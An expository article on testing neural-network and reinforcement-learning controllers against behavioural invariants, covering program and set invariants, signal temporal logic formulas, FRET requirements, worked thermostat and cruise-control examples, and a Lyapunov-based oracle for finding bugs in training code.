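# Testing a learning control agent with behavioural invariants

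## What a learning controller is and what it means to guarantee its behaviour

A controller is a device or program that keeps some physical quantity where people want it. A thermostat holds a room at a comfortable temperature, an autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude, and a robot arm's software moves the gripper to its target. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns the controller's measurements into actions. In a learning controller, a training algorithm produces that rule by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network over many trials, until the network's actions earn a high score or resemble an expert's. Engineers usually can't work out the resulting rule by inspecting the network.

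People who want to rely on such a controller therefore need another way to establish how it will behave. They can state a behavioural invariant, which is a condition that every admissible run of the controller must satisfy, and then check by simulation or proof whether the runs satisfy it.

### The closed loop and the policy

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* describes sensors that measure the quantity of interest, a controller that processes their signals and drives the actuators, and actuators that act on the plant. The loop is closed because each action changes the plant and therefore the next measurement. A decision that looks harmless can cause trouble twenty steps later, so testers examine whole runs as well as single decisions.

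Take a thermostat that reads the temperature of a room every ten minutes and switches a heater on if the reading is below 20 °C and off otherwise. Suppose that in ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature x and the outdoor temperature T, and that the heater adds 3 degrees when it is on. The next temperature is then

x′ = 0.9x + 0.1T + 3u,

where u is 1 with the heater on and 0 with it off. The room is the plant, the equation is a model of the plant, and "on below 20" is the control law.

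A learning controller replaces the hand-written control law with a policy, a mapping from observations to actions that is now typically a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a spaceship that learns to land. The spaceship observes its position, angle, angular velocity and whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing, and it earns reward for landing in the target area. Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations instead of a reward, fitting the policy to them so that the network does roughly what the demonstrator did in similar situations.

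How long a test result stays relevant depends on whether the policy changes afterwards. If training has stopped for good, the controller that engineers test is the one that goes into service. But developers often train again between releases. Training is random in both the network's initial weights and the situations it meets, and Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that separately trained policies typically behave differently. Good test results for last year's policy are therefore weak evidence about this year's, even if the task and the training code are the same. The hardest case is a controller that keeps learning in operation. Its policy changes over the course of a day, so a claim about its behaviour has to cover the updates as well as the actions.

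### Three meanings of "invariant"

The word comes from two older fields, and its sense here differs a little from both.

In programming, an invariant is an assertion that a step of the program preserves. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that if the proposition before a command is true, the one after it is true too. By induction on the number of commands, if the proposition at the program's entrance is true, so is the one at its exit. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned the idea into a rule that if one pass through a loop preserves an assertion, the assertion still holds after any number of passes. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with r for what remains and q for the count. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with r = 17 and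 q = 0, then moves to 12 and 1, to 7 and 2, and to 2 and 3. The equation 17 = r + 5q holds throughout, and this makes the final answer correct.

In control theory, an invariant is a set of states. A set is positively invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it forever, a definition restated in *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013). This definition assumes that the controller already determines the inputs. When the inputs are still to be chosen, the set is controlled invariant if some admissible input keeps the trajectories inside. In *Set invariance in control*, Blanchini (1999) surveyed the uses of such sets, from robustness analysis to the design of controllers that must respect constraints.

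The third meaning, which is the one that matters for testing, is a condition on whole runs. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions that one simulation produces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property of a program as a set of such sequences. The program has the property if every sequence it can generate is in the set. A behavioural invariant is a property of this kind that applies only to runs that meet stated assumptions.

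The thermostat shows how the three senses of invariant are related. Suppose the outdoor temperature stays between 0 and 10 °C, and consider the indoor band from 18 to 22 °C. If the room is between 18 and 20, the heater is on, and ten minutes later the temperature is at least 0.9 × 18 + 3 = 19.2 and less than 0.9 × 20 + 1 + 3 = 22. If the room is between 20 and 22, the heater is off, and the next temperature is between 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 0.9 × 22 + 1 = 20.8. One pass of the thermostat's program therefore preserves the assertion "the temperature is between 18 and 22", which makes it an invariant in Floyd's and Hoare's sense. It follows that the band is a positively invariant set of the closed loop, and so every run that starts in the band satisfies the behavioural invariant "the temperature is between 18 and 22 at every reading". Researchers call a condition inductive when each step preserves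 it, and safety proofs generally use such a condition.

A different thermostat could hold the room in a narrower band than this one does. A controller given the outdoor temperature can predict how warm the room would be in ten minutes without heating, and heat if the prediction is 18.5 or lower. This keeps the room between 18.5 and 21.5, so that band is controlled invariant. It is not positively invariant under the "on below 20" rule, because on a freezing day that rule lets the room drop from 20 degrees to 18.

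Conditions on runs can express requirements that a set of permitted temperatures cannot, such as "whenever the room is below 18 degrees, it is back at 18 or above within five readings". Whether 16 degrees is acceptable here depends on the readings that follow. The hand-written rule meets this requirement from any starting temperature of 10 degrees or higher. On the coldest day allowed, the readings after a start at 10 are 12, 13.8, 15.4, 16.9 and 18.2. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured signals over time, can state such requirements precisely. Simpler "always" requirements are also common. In HSolver's *HEATING*, a benchmark problem for verification software, two heaters serve three rooms, and the temperature in every room must always stay above 14.

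### Test cases, runs and oracles

To test a controller is to produce runs and judge them. Betten and colleagues define a test case as a pair: a starting state, and a key that determines all the pseudo-random choices the simulator will make. If the policy itself picks actions at random, they replace the random pick with the most likely action. The pair then fixes the run completely, so anyone who repeats a failing test gets the same failure. (For a controller that learns while it runs, the pair is not enough. The tester would also have to fix the network's numbers at the start and any randomness in the updates.)

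A test oracle decides whether a test passed. In Betten and colleagues' formulation, it takes a run and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. In Gross and colleagues' example of the landing spaceship, the test case starts the ship at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks that it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. A monitor is one kind of oracle, a program that evaluates a behavioural invariant on a run.

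A failed test is informative about the policy only if some policy could have passed it. Betten and colleagues call a test case solvable if some sequence of actions from the starting state meets the criterion. If the thermostat test starts at 5 degrees and requires 18 at the next reading, every controller fails it, and the fault is in the test. Deciding in advance which starting states are solvable takes expert knowledge of the task. Betten and colleagues avoid this by running each candidate test on several trained policies and keeping only tests that at least one policy passes. They prefer tests that most of the other policies fail. This method is conservative, since it also discards any solvable test that all of those policies fail.

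### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has three parts: the condition, the assumptions under which it holds, and the grounds for believing it. "The thermostat keeps the room between 18 and 22 degrees" states only the condition. The assumptions are that the room starts in that range, the outdoor temperature stays between 0 and 10 degrees, the sensor reads correctly, and the room and heater behave as the equation describes. The grounds are four lines of arithmetic. Simulating ten thousand winter days without a violation would give weaker grounds for the same condition under the same assumptions.

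Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, express the verification methods they survey in a common form that includes the first two parts: for all starting states in some set, the given network, operating in a given environment, generates runs that satisfy a given formula. Hoare's notation for programs has the same structure, with a precondition, a program and a result. He acknowledged that a proof applies only to a machine that satisfies the axioms the proof used, and that even if the program, compiler and hardware design were all proved correct, the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in the results.

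The assumptions behind a guarantee need particular scrutiny when the controller learns, because its policy adapts to the conditions it was trained in. Gross and colleagues describe a spaceship that lands well under ideal conditions but makes risky sideways manoeuvres when the slope of the ground or the gravity changes slightly. A guarantee that assumes the training conditions would still be true of this spaceship, but it would not apply to landings where the slope or gravity is different.

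### One bad run refutes, no number of good runs proves

A behavioural invariant is a claim that every run meeting the assumptions satisfies the condition. A single run that meets the assumptions but breaks the condition refutes the claim. If the starting states form a continuum, no finite number of successful runs can prove the claim, because some starting states always remain untested.

Suppose a network has learned to do the thermostat's job perfectly, except that it leaves the heater off when the reading is strictly between 18.40 and 18.41 degrees. An engineer tests a single step from each of 41 starting temperatures, spaced a tenth of a degree apart from 18 to 22, at every whole-degree outdoor temperature from 0 to 10. All 451 tests pass. But from 18.405 degrees on a freezing day, the room falls to about 16.6, so the claim is false. A large network can have such a flaw in far more places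 than a hand-written rule with one threshold.

Exhaustive testing is possible in principle, because a simulator stores temperatures as numbers with finitely many digits, but there are too many cases to test in practice. The usual double-precision format has about 10¹⁵ distinct numbers between 18 and 22, and a spaceship's state includes several such quantities, so the counts multiply. Betten and colleagues rule out exhaustive testing for this reason. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that falsification, the deliberate search for a violating run, is effective at finding faults but guarantees nothing when it finds none, whereas a proof covers all executions. As Hoare described in 1969, a programmer who tries a reasonably wide variety of cases and sees the program work on them is tempted to believe that it will always work.

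A violating run refutes a guarantee only if the run meets the guarantee's assumptions. If the outdoor temperature in the simulation falls to −20, outside the assumed range, a cold room does not refute the guarantee. The run also refutes only a claim about the simulated plant, which may differ from the real one. Whether a run can refute a requirement at all depends on the requirement's form. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, explains that a violation of a safety property shows up in a finite portion of an execution, while a violation of a liveness property, which requires only that something happen eventually, does not. If the requirement is that the room eventually reach 18 degrees, no simulation of any length can refute it by observation alone, because the room might still warm up later. Adding a deadline, even one of a billion years, makes the requirement a safety property on Lamport's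 account. Nobody will simulate a billion years, so the conditions that engineers check in simulation have time limits short enough to simulate.

### Why high average reward is not a guarantee

Reinforcement learning optimises an average score, but a behavioural invariant applies to each run separately. A controller can therefore score highly and still be unsafe in some runs.

Suppose two learned thermostats are scored on each winter day, with more points for using less energy. Thermostat A scores 90 on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it lets the pipes freeze and scores −100. Thermostat B heats more generously, scores 85 every day and never lets the pipes freeze. A's average is (999 × 90 − 100) / 1,000 = 89.81, compared with B's 85. A therefore ranks higher under training that maximises average reward, even though it violates the requirement that the pipes never freeze.

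A heavier penalty for a frozen day could rank B above A, but the penalty needed depends on how rare A's failure is, which the designer usually does not know beforehand. Here, a frozen day would have to score below −4,910. If the failure happened on one day in a million, the figure would be about −5 million. Reinforcement learning also commonly discounts later rewards, which weakens a delayed penalty. At a discount of 1% per step, a penalty of 100 points that arrives 500 steps after the decisive mistake counts for about two thirds of a point when the mistake is made.

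A reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Gross and colleagues' spaceship may hit the ground at high speed because its reward puts too much emphasis on landing quickly, and in that case a higher score comes with worse behaviour.

A controller can also satisfy an invariant without accomplishing its task. Lamport notes that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section (the stretch of code that only one process may execute at a time) trivially keeps two processes from being there together. Similarly, a spaceship that hovers until the simulation ends satisfies the invariant that it never hits the ground too fast, but it never lands.

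## Writing a guarantee as a formula over runs

To check a guarantee on a recorded run, an engineer needs a condition that is either true or false of that run. "The car keeps a safe distance" is too vague, because people can disagree about what distance is safe, how long the car must keep it, and how hard the car in front may brake. Engineers settle these questions and then write the result as a formula, usually in signal temporal logic (STL).

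### From a claim to a precise condition

Many guarantees start in a hazard analysis, where engineers go through a task stage by stage and list what could go wrong. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) worked from 146 requirements from such an analysis of a robot that helps people dress. The analysts had examined the robot's behaviour using five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Late", for example, leads to a condition with a time limit. Other guarantees come from a physical limit, such as the ground below an aircraft, or from a designer's claim that a levitating magnet will settle where the operator wants it.

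One sentence in the source often contains several conditions. The dressing robot had to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, so a robot that did only one of these would have complied. Chakraborty and colleagues split the sentence into three requirements, one of which was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing. After all the splitting and merging, they had 117 distinct requirements. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which 14 requirements in ordinary English grew to 42.

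The next step is to name the signals, which are the quantities that the simulator records and the condition refers to. This takes care even for the thermostat of the previous section, which switches the heater on below 20 °C and is meant to keep the room between 18 and 22, because the simulator has both the true temperature and the sensor's reading. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the heater may stay on at a true temperature of just under 20.2, and ten minutes later the room can reach almost 0.9 × 20.2 + 1 + 3 = 22.18. The heater may also stay off at 19.8, and then the room can fall to 17.82. A guarantee about comfort should use the true temperature, although the controller only receives the reading, and should allow a tolerance of about 0.2 degrees at each end of the band.

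The next step is to state the assumptions, which are the range of starting states and everything the outside world may do during the run. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition among programs that search for violating runs, gives such ranges for each test problem. For a car's automatic gearbox, the throttle may be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the brake anywhere from 0 to 325, and the guarantee also covers drivers who press both pedals at once. An engineer who doesn't care about such drivers has to exclude them explicitly, or a search may return runs that nobody wants to fix.

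The engineer then chooses the numbers: a bound, a time window and a tolerance. The source may contain only an adjective. In the dressing robot's requirements, "timely" became 30 seconds in some places and five ticks of the clock in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Chakraborty and colleagues took these figures from an expert who had run dressing experiments, and spent about ten hours with that expert on unclear requirements. (The probability makes the collision requirement a different kind of claim. It concerns how often the robot succeeds over many runs, so one failure can't refute it, and standard STL can't express it.)

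Units cause mistakes too. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft that must be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour. If the simulator uses metres and seconds, the formula needs 3,048 for the altitude, 102.89 for the speed and 1,800 for the time limit. Writing 30 for the time limit would give the aircraft 30 seconds instead of 30 minutes.

### Signal temporal logic

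STL formulas start from comparisons such as x ≥ 18, where x is a signal. Each comparison is true or false at each moment of a run. "Not", "and" and "or" combine comparisons in the usual way. The implication φ → ψ, "if φ then ψ", is false only at moments when φ is true and ψ is false.

Three further operators refer to a stretch of time, counted from the current moment t:

- G[a, b] φ, "always φ", is true at t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
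- F[a, b] φ, "eventually φ", is true at t if φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a, b] ψ, "φ until ψ", is true at t if ψ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of the run. Of the three temporal operators, the language strictly needs only "until". *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) defines "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ".

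The thermostat requirement "whenever the room is below 18 degrees, it is back at 18 or above within five readings" can now be written out. Five readings take 50 minutes, so over one day the formula is

G[0, 24 h] (x < 18 → F[0, 50 min] (x ≥ 18)).

One run from the previous section starts at 10 degrees on a freezing day and continues with 12, 13.8, 15.4, 16.9 and 18.2. At the start, x < 18 is true, so the part after the arrow must also be true, and it is, because the reading after 50 minutes is 18.2. The next four readings are also below 18, and each is followed by the 18.2 within 50 minutes. At 18.2 the part before the arrow is false, so the implication is true whatever the later readings are. The time windows of nested operators add up, so evaluating the whole formula requires a run that lasts 24 hours and 50 minutes.

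If the inner F were replaced with G, the formula would require that whenever the room is below 18, it is also at 18 or above from that same moment through the next 50 minutes. This is impossible, so a run would satisfy the formula only if the room never fell below 18.

Language models make the same kind of mistake when they translate English into STL. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that wrote F instead of G for a signal that "remains" below a value. Given a requirement that a car brake when the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse, the model left out the condition about reverse gear. The resulting formula would make the car brake for traffic behind it on a motorway. The paper's improved system produced the reference formula in 68% of cases on one test set and 60% on another. These figures somewhat understate correctness, because they count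 an equivalent formula as wrong if it is written differently, but an engineer would still have to check every translation.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

The requirement "the room eventually reaches 18 degrees", with no deadline, is written F[0, ∞) (x ≥ 18). No finite run can refute this liveness property, because the room might still warm up after the run ends.

Some versions of STL allow the infinite interval anyway. *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (2018) does, but evaluates formulas on finite recordings. "Eventually" then means "before the recording ends", so the verdict depends on when the tester stops the simulator. The freezing-day run fails if the tester stops it after 40 minutes, at 16.9 degrees, and passes if the tester stops it after 50, even though the thermostat and the room are the same.

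With the deadline written in, as F[0, 50 min] (x ≥ 18), a run that has not reached 18 within 50 minutes violates the formula, whatever happens later. Before the deadline, the verdict may still be undecided. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) developed a way to evaluate formulas on such partial runs, so that testers can follow a formula during the simulation. "Always" has the opposite problem, because without an end time, one reading below 18 refutes "the room is always at 18 or above", but no finite run can confirm it. Engineers therefore put an end time on both operators, so that every run that is long enough has a verdict.

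Tests of learning controllers use deadlines this way. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among programs that try to prove properties of neural-network controllers. In one problem, a network has to bring a small vehicle to a target position, nearly at rest and pointing in the right direction, within 10 seconds.

### A cruise controller, worked in full

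Another problem in the same competition is an adaptive cruise control. It drives a car at a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) but has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Every tenth of a second it outputs a commanded acceleration. The car responds with a lag, and its actual acceleration closes about 86% of the gap to the commanded value in one second.

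The hazard is that the car ahead suddenly brakes. The formula needs two signals, the distance D between the cars in metres and the controlled car's own speed v in metres per second. The assumptions fix how the run starts and what the car ahead does:

- The car ahead starts at a position between 90 and 110 m, at a speed between 32 and 32.2 m/s.
- The controlled car starts between 10 and 11 m, at a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s.
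- Neither car is accelerating at the start.
- The car ahead then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s².

The bound is 10 metres plus the distance that the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s this comes to 52 metres. The window is 5 seconds, and there is no tolerance. The formula is

G[0, 5 s] (D ≥ 10 + 1.4v).

Before testing anything, an engineer should check that the condition holds at the start of every admissible run, since otherwise some tests would fail no matter what the controller did. The smallest possible starting distance is 90 − 11 = 79 metres. The largest safe distance that the formula can require at the start is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres. Even in the worst case, then, the car starts with 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 metres to spare. (A monitor can compute such a margin for the whole run, which is the idea behind robustness values.)

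Sasaki and colleagues introduce the problem as checking whether a collision occurs within the next 5 seconds, but their formula requires a safe distance, which is a stronger condition. Proving the formula would therefore also rule out collisions, but a run that violates it may be harmless. For example, a car driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 50 metres violates the formula without being close to a collision. An engineer who wanted to write the weaker condition would have to account for the length of the cars. If both positions refer to the front bumpers, two ordinary cars touch when D is still about 4.5 metres, so the obvious formula D > 0 would still hold when they collided. The 10 metres in the actual bound avoid this problem.

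With a 5-second window, satisfying the formula is weak evidence that the network has learned to respond to traffic at all, because a controller that never brakes also satisfies it. Suppose a controller ignores the car ahead and holds 30.2 m/s. From the worst starting position, the car ahead has slowed to about 23 m/s after 5 seconds, but the gap has only shrunk to about 67 metres, well above 52.28. If the car ahead kept braking, the gap would become too small after about 6.6 seconds, and D would reach zero after about 10.3. A 7-second window would therefore be enough to distinguish this controller from one that brakes, but longer windows make proofs harder.

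### Four recurring patterns

Requirements for very different machines often have the same form. The table shows four patterns with formulas from Khandait and colleagues, slightly rewritten for readability. In the fuel formula, μ is the relative error of the engine's air-fuel ratio. In the magnet formula, e is the distance between the magnet's position and the requested position, Ref, and c is a tolerance of 0.005 + 0.03 × Ref. In the gearbox formula, ω is the engine speed and v the car's speed.

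| Pattern | System | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | G[0, 15 s] (altitude > 0) | For 15 seconds, the aircraft stays above the ground. |
| Response | Fuel control in a car engine | G[11, 50 s] (jump → G[1, 5 s] (−0.008 < μ < 0.008)) | From 1 to 5 seconds after the throttle jumps, the air-fuel ratio is within 0.8% of its target. |
| Settling | Levitating magnet with a neural-network controller | G[1, 37 s] (e > c → F[0, 2 s] G[0, 1 s] (e < c)) | Whenever the magnet is off target, a full second on target begins within 2 seconds. |
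| Conditional limit | Automatic gearbox | G[0, 30 s] (ω < 3000) → G[0, 4 s] (v < 35) | If the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4. |

The bound is the simplest pattern, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions. The guarantee covers only runs in which the F-16 starts with its nose pointing 63 to 72 degrees down. The formula includes no safety margin, so an aircraft that clears the ground by a metre satisfies it.

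In the response pattern, "jump" has to describe an event. Khandait and colleagues define an upward jump as a moment when the throttle angle is below 8.8 degrees and exceeds 40 within the next 0.05 seconds, and a downward jump as the reverse. If an engineer wrote "the throttle is above 40" instead, the requirement would apply the whole time the throttle stayed above 40. English is often ambiguous about this, and "rises above 40" can mean either crossing 40 or being above it. When Ye and colleagues built a collection of translated requirements, they treated such phrases as events only if the requirement explicitly described a change.

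With this pattern, the run must also be long enough to cover every window. In the fuel problem, a jump at 50 seconds starts a window that ends at 55, but the minimum simulation time is 51 seconds. A run of that length cuts off the window of any jump after 46 seconds. The tester should either simulate for 55 seconds or end the outer window at 46. The magnet's last window ends at 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which is the length of its runs.

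The claim behind the settling formula was that the magnet "eventually stabilizes" near the requested position with a small error. The formula is more precise because it adds a deadline, but weaker because it lets the magnet keep leaving the target. For example, a magnet could repeatedly spend one second on target and then slightly less than two seconds off target. It would satisfy the formula because, whenever it is off target, a full second on target begins within 2 seconds. Yet it would spend almost two thirds of its time off target and never stabilise. A response formula would exclude this behaviour by requiring the magnet to be on target from 2 seconds after each change in the requested position until the next change. The tolerance also matters, partly because it affects how hard it is for a search to find a violation.

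The controller can influence whether the limit in the gearbox formula applies, because the "if" part depends on engine speed, which depends on the gear the controller selects. Suppose the car exceeds 35 in the third second. If the controller then shifts down at second 29 and the engine speed passes 3,000, the "if" part becomes false and the run counts as a pass. A network trained to satisfy the formula could learn this trick without anyone designing it. It is safer to include in the "if" part only things the controller can't affect, such as the driver's pedals or the slope of the road. Even then, some runs will pass because the "if" part never came true, and testers should count these vacuous passes separately.

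### Structured English, pre-conditions and post-conditions

Many engineers don't want to write temporal logic by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program that accepts requirements in a restricted form of English and generates formulas from them. A requirement consists of fields in a fixed order: the mode of operation in which it applies, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a timing and a response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. One of the dressing robot's requirements reads:

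Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

FRET's formula for this applies at the start of the run, if a corrective action is needed then, and at each later moment when the need begins. At each of these moments, it uses "eventually" with a 30-second limit to require a corrective action. If the need lasts for ten minutes, a single action within the first 30 seconds is enough. With "whenever" in place of "upon", the requirement would apply at every moment of the ten minutes, and the robot would have to keep acting. Engineers can miss such differences, and according to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET includes a simulator, diagrams and written explanations to show them.

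Testers can use the generated formulas directly. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) describes how FRET translates requirements into contracts that another tool checks during simulations in Simulink, a common program for modelling control systems. Farrell and colleagues built monitors by hand from the FRET requirements for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit, and ran them in simulation and on the physical test bed. The monitors revealed mistakes in the requirements.

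If a requirement gives no timing, FRET defaults to "eventually" with no deadline, which no finite run can refute. In the rocket-stage project, 17 of the 20 requirements had either no timing or "eventually", and so did 14 of the 42 for the aircraft engine. Chakraborty and colleagues left the timing out of only four of their 117 requirements. FRET's language also has no way to write "for every sensor". Even so, the industrial partner in *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) found the structured versions much clearer than the original English, and valued having to think about what each requirement meant.

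An engineer can also write a guarantee in the older form of a pre-condition and a post-condition, where if the first is true beforehand, the second must be true afterwards. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (Niazi, 2017) uses this form for invariants that observers inside a simulation check as it runs. In its forest-fire model, the pre-condition is that a tree is burning, and the post-condition is that a fire-danger index, calculated from the weather, is in its dangerous range. A tree burning in cold, wet weather would violate the invariant, but a dangerous index without a fire would not. This form is easy to read, but it doesn't specify how long "afterwards" lasts. An engineer can add that in STL by writing G (pre → F[0, d] post), where d is the deadline and G ("always") is also given an end time.

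People are bad at judging what a formula permits, whichever notation they use. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL formulas that restricted how a team could move in a game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to accept formulas that permitted a losing plan. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so structured English may not help much either, although the study did not test FRET.

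A more reliable check is to write a few short runs by hand, decide whether each should pass, and evaluate the formula on all of them. The most useful are bad runs that the formula might wrongly accept. A short run with the oscillating magnet would have quickly exposed the weakness in the settling formula.

### Typical errors

Engineers often forget to state their assumptions about how a run starts. FRET can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements all at once. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran this check on their six categories of requirements, four contained groups that no robot could satisfy at the first moment, because nobody had described the robot's starting state. The thermostat has the same problem if the requirement is just "the room is always at 18 degrees or above", because a run that starts at 5 degrees violates it before the controller has done anything.

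Another error is to set a bound that no controller could meet. On a freezing day, a room that starts at 10 degrees reaches only 16.9 after 40 minutes with the heater on the whole time. Every thermostat would miss a 40-minute deadline for reaching 18, so the engineer has to allow 50 minutes or assume a start of at least 11.8 degrees. The word "immediately", which appears in 44 of the dressing robot's 117 requirements, can cause the same problem because in FRET it means the same time step. If the robot loses track of the user, its motion has to be zero in that same step, but a moving arm needs time to stop. A monitor that checked the arm's measured speed against this formula would report a violation whenever the arm was moving as the robot lost track of the user.

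Two requirements can also conflict even if each is reasonable on its own. One of the dressing robot's requirements made it confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Another made it use several means of communication before confirming, if the user's speech was incomplete. FRET's check found the conflict. For STL, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking a set of requirements for consistency as an important open problem. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a controller can meet the requirements, since it only means that some run satisfies them all. "The room stays at 18 °C or above" is consistent because it holds on a mild day. But if the assumptions allow a long spell at −20 °C, no controller can meet it, because the room cools towards 10 °C even with the heater always on.

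A tolerance chosen to fit the controller is the hardest error to notice afterwards. Suppose a learned thermostat lets the room reach 22.6 degrees in testing, and the engineer raises the limit from 22 to 23. Every test now passes, and the new guarantee may even be true, but the limit describes what this controller happens to do. If the next version reached 23.1, the same reasoning would justify raising the limit again. Engineers can guard against this by writing down the reason for each number before looking at any test results. A sensor error of 0.2 degrees is a good reason for a tolerance of 0.2, because the error stays the same when the controller changes.

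Numbers based on experience with existing machines need the same scrutiny. The dressing robot's threshold of 0.9 for detecting potential collisions came from an expert's work in the laboratory, so it may reflect what present robots can do. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would meet this threshold. Whether that is good enough depends on how hard the arm can push against a person.

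## Choosing a condition when the right outcome cannot be written down

An STL formula describes an outcome, such as a minimum distance or a deadline, but for many controllers nobody can say which outcome is right. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two controllers that balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands on its pivot. Controller A steadies the rod in 10 seconds on average but overshoots by 15 degrees in the worst case. Controller B takes 15 seconds but never overshoots by more than 5 degrees. Neither is wrong, and nobody can say exactly how hard the motor should push at each moment. Software testers call this lack of a known right answer the oracle problem.

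When testers cannot write down the right outcome, they can use indirect conditions instead. They can check whether the system keeps getting closer to its target, whether related situations lead to related behaviour, whether the controller's predictions are possible, and whether the training code follows the definition of its algorithm.

### Stability conditions

Many controllers must bring a system to a target and keep it there. A tester can measure progress with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Engineers also use such functions to prove stability, but a tester only has to compute V along simulated runs and look for steps where it rises.

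Suppose x is the distance from the target and grows by 20% per step without control, so that x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's action. The control law u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x. For linear systems, engineers find a Lyapunov function V = Px² by solving the Lyapunov equation. Here the equation is 0.5²P − P + Q = 0, where Q can be any positive number. With Q = 1, P is 4/3 and V = (4/3)x². From x = 3, one step lowers V from 12 to 3. A learned controller that pushed too weakly, with u = −0.1x, would let x grow to 3.3 and V to 14.5, so the rise in V would reveal the problem after one step.

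Zhang and colleagues use this idea to test the programs that train controllers. Their oracle works in four steps:

1. It generates 20 random linear systems, each with two state variables, two control inputs, a control law that stabilises it, and the matching V.
2. It runs the training program on each system, with a reward that increases as V falls and as the state approaches the target. The program doesn't receive the stabilising control law.
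3. For each of the 20 trained controllers, it picks 800 random states, simulates one step from each, and counts how often V falls.
4. A controller passes if V falls in a large enough share of the states, and the training program passes if a large enough share of its controllers do.

A stabilising control law exists for every system, so a training program that works should find something close to it.

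The study covered three learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and TD3, from the widely used library Stable-Baselines3. Zhang and colleagues made 56 buggy versions. Three contained real bugs from the library's history, and the other 53 contained planted bugs of types listed in an earlier survey, most of which were in the code that updates the network. For comparison, they used 56 versions they presumed correct, namely the three originals and copies of them with harmless extra instructions. The table shows results for four of the 15 pairs of thresholds they tried.

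| Required share of states / of controllers | Bugs found (of 56) | False alarms (of 56) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 75% | 45 | 15 | 77% |
| 97.5% / 75% | 36 | 2 | 80% |
| 95% / 75% | 34 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% / 25% | 20 | 0 | 68% |
| Human panel | 38 | 38 | 50% |

The three human panelists looked at recorded runs from two standard control tasks. A program counted as buggy if they thought any of its six runs had reached a faulty state. Their accuracy was no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the humans, whose work cost about $61, against $8 for the oracle. But the panel spent only about six hours on 672 runs, or half a minute per run, and one suspicious run was enough to label a program buggy. The study is therefore weak evidence that the oracle would beat careful experts.

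All 15 false alarms at the strictest setting were for TD3. That setting flagged all 30 versions of TD3, so it could not separate the buggy ones from the correct ones. A2C and PPO had no false alarms at any setting. Lowering the required share of states to 97.5% removed 13 of the 15 false alarms, which suggests that the correct TD3 controllers let V rise in only a few of the 800 states. The low false-alarm rates at the other settings are less impressive than they look, because the 56 correct versions are essentially three programs.

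A good controller can let V rise near its target. Suppose V = (x − 20)² for the "on below 20" thermostat. When the room cools from 20 degrees to 18 on a freezing day, V rises from 0 to 4, although the room is still within its permitted band. The tester can therefore require V to fall only when the room is outside the band. The thermostat passes this test. From 10 degrees, for example, V falls from 100 to 64 in one step.

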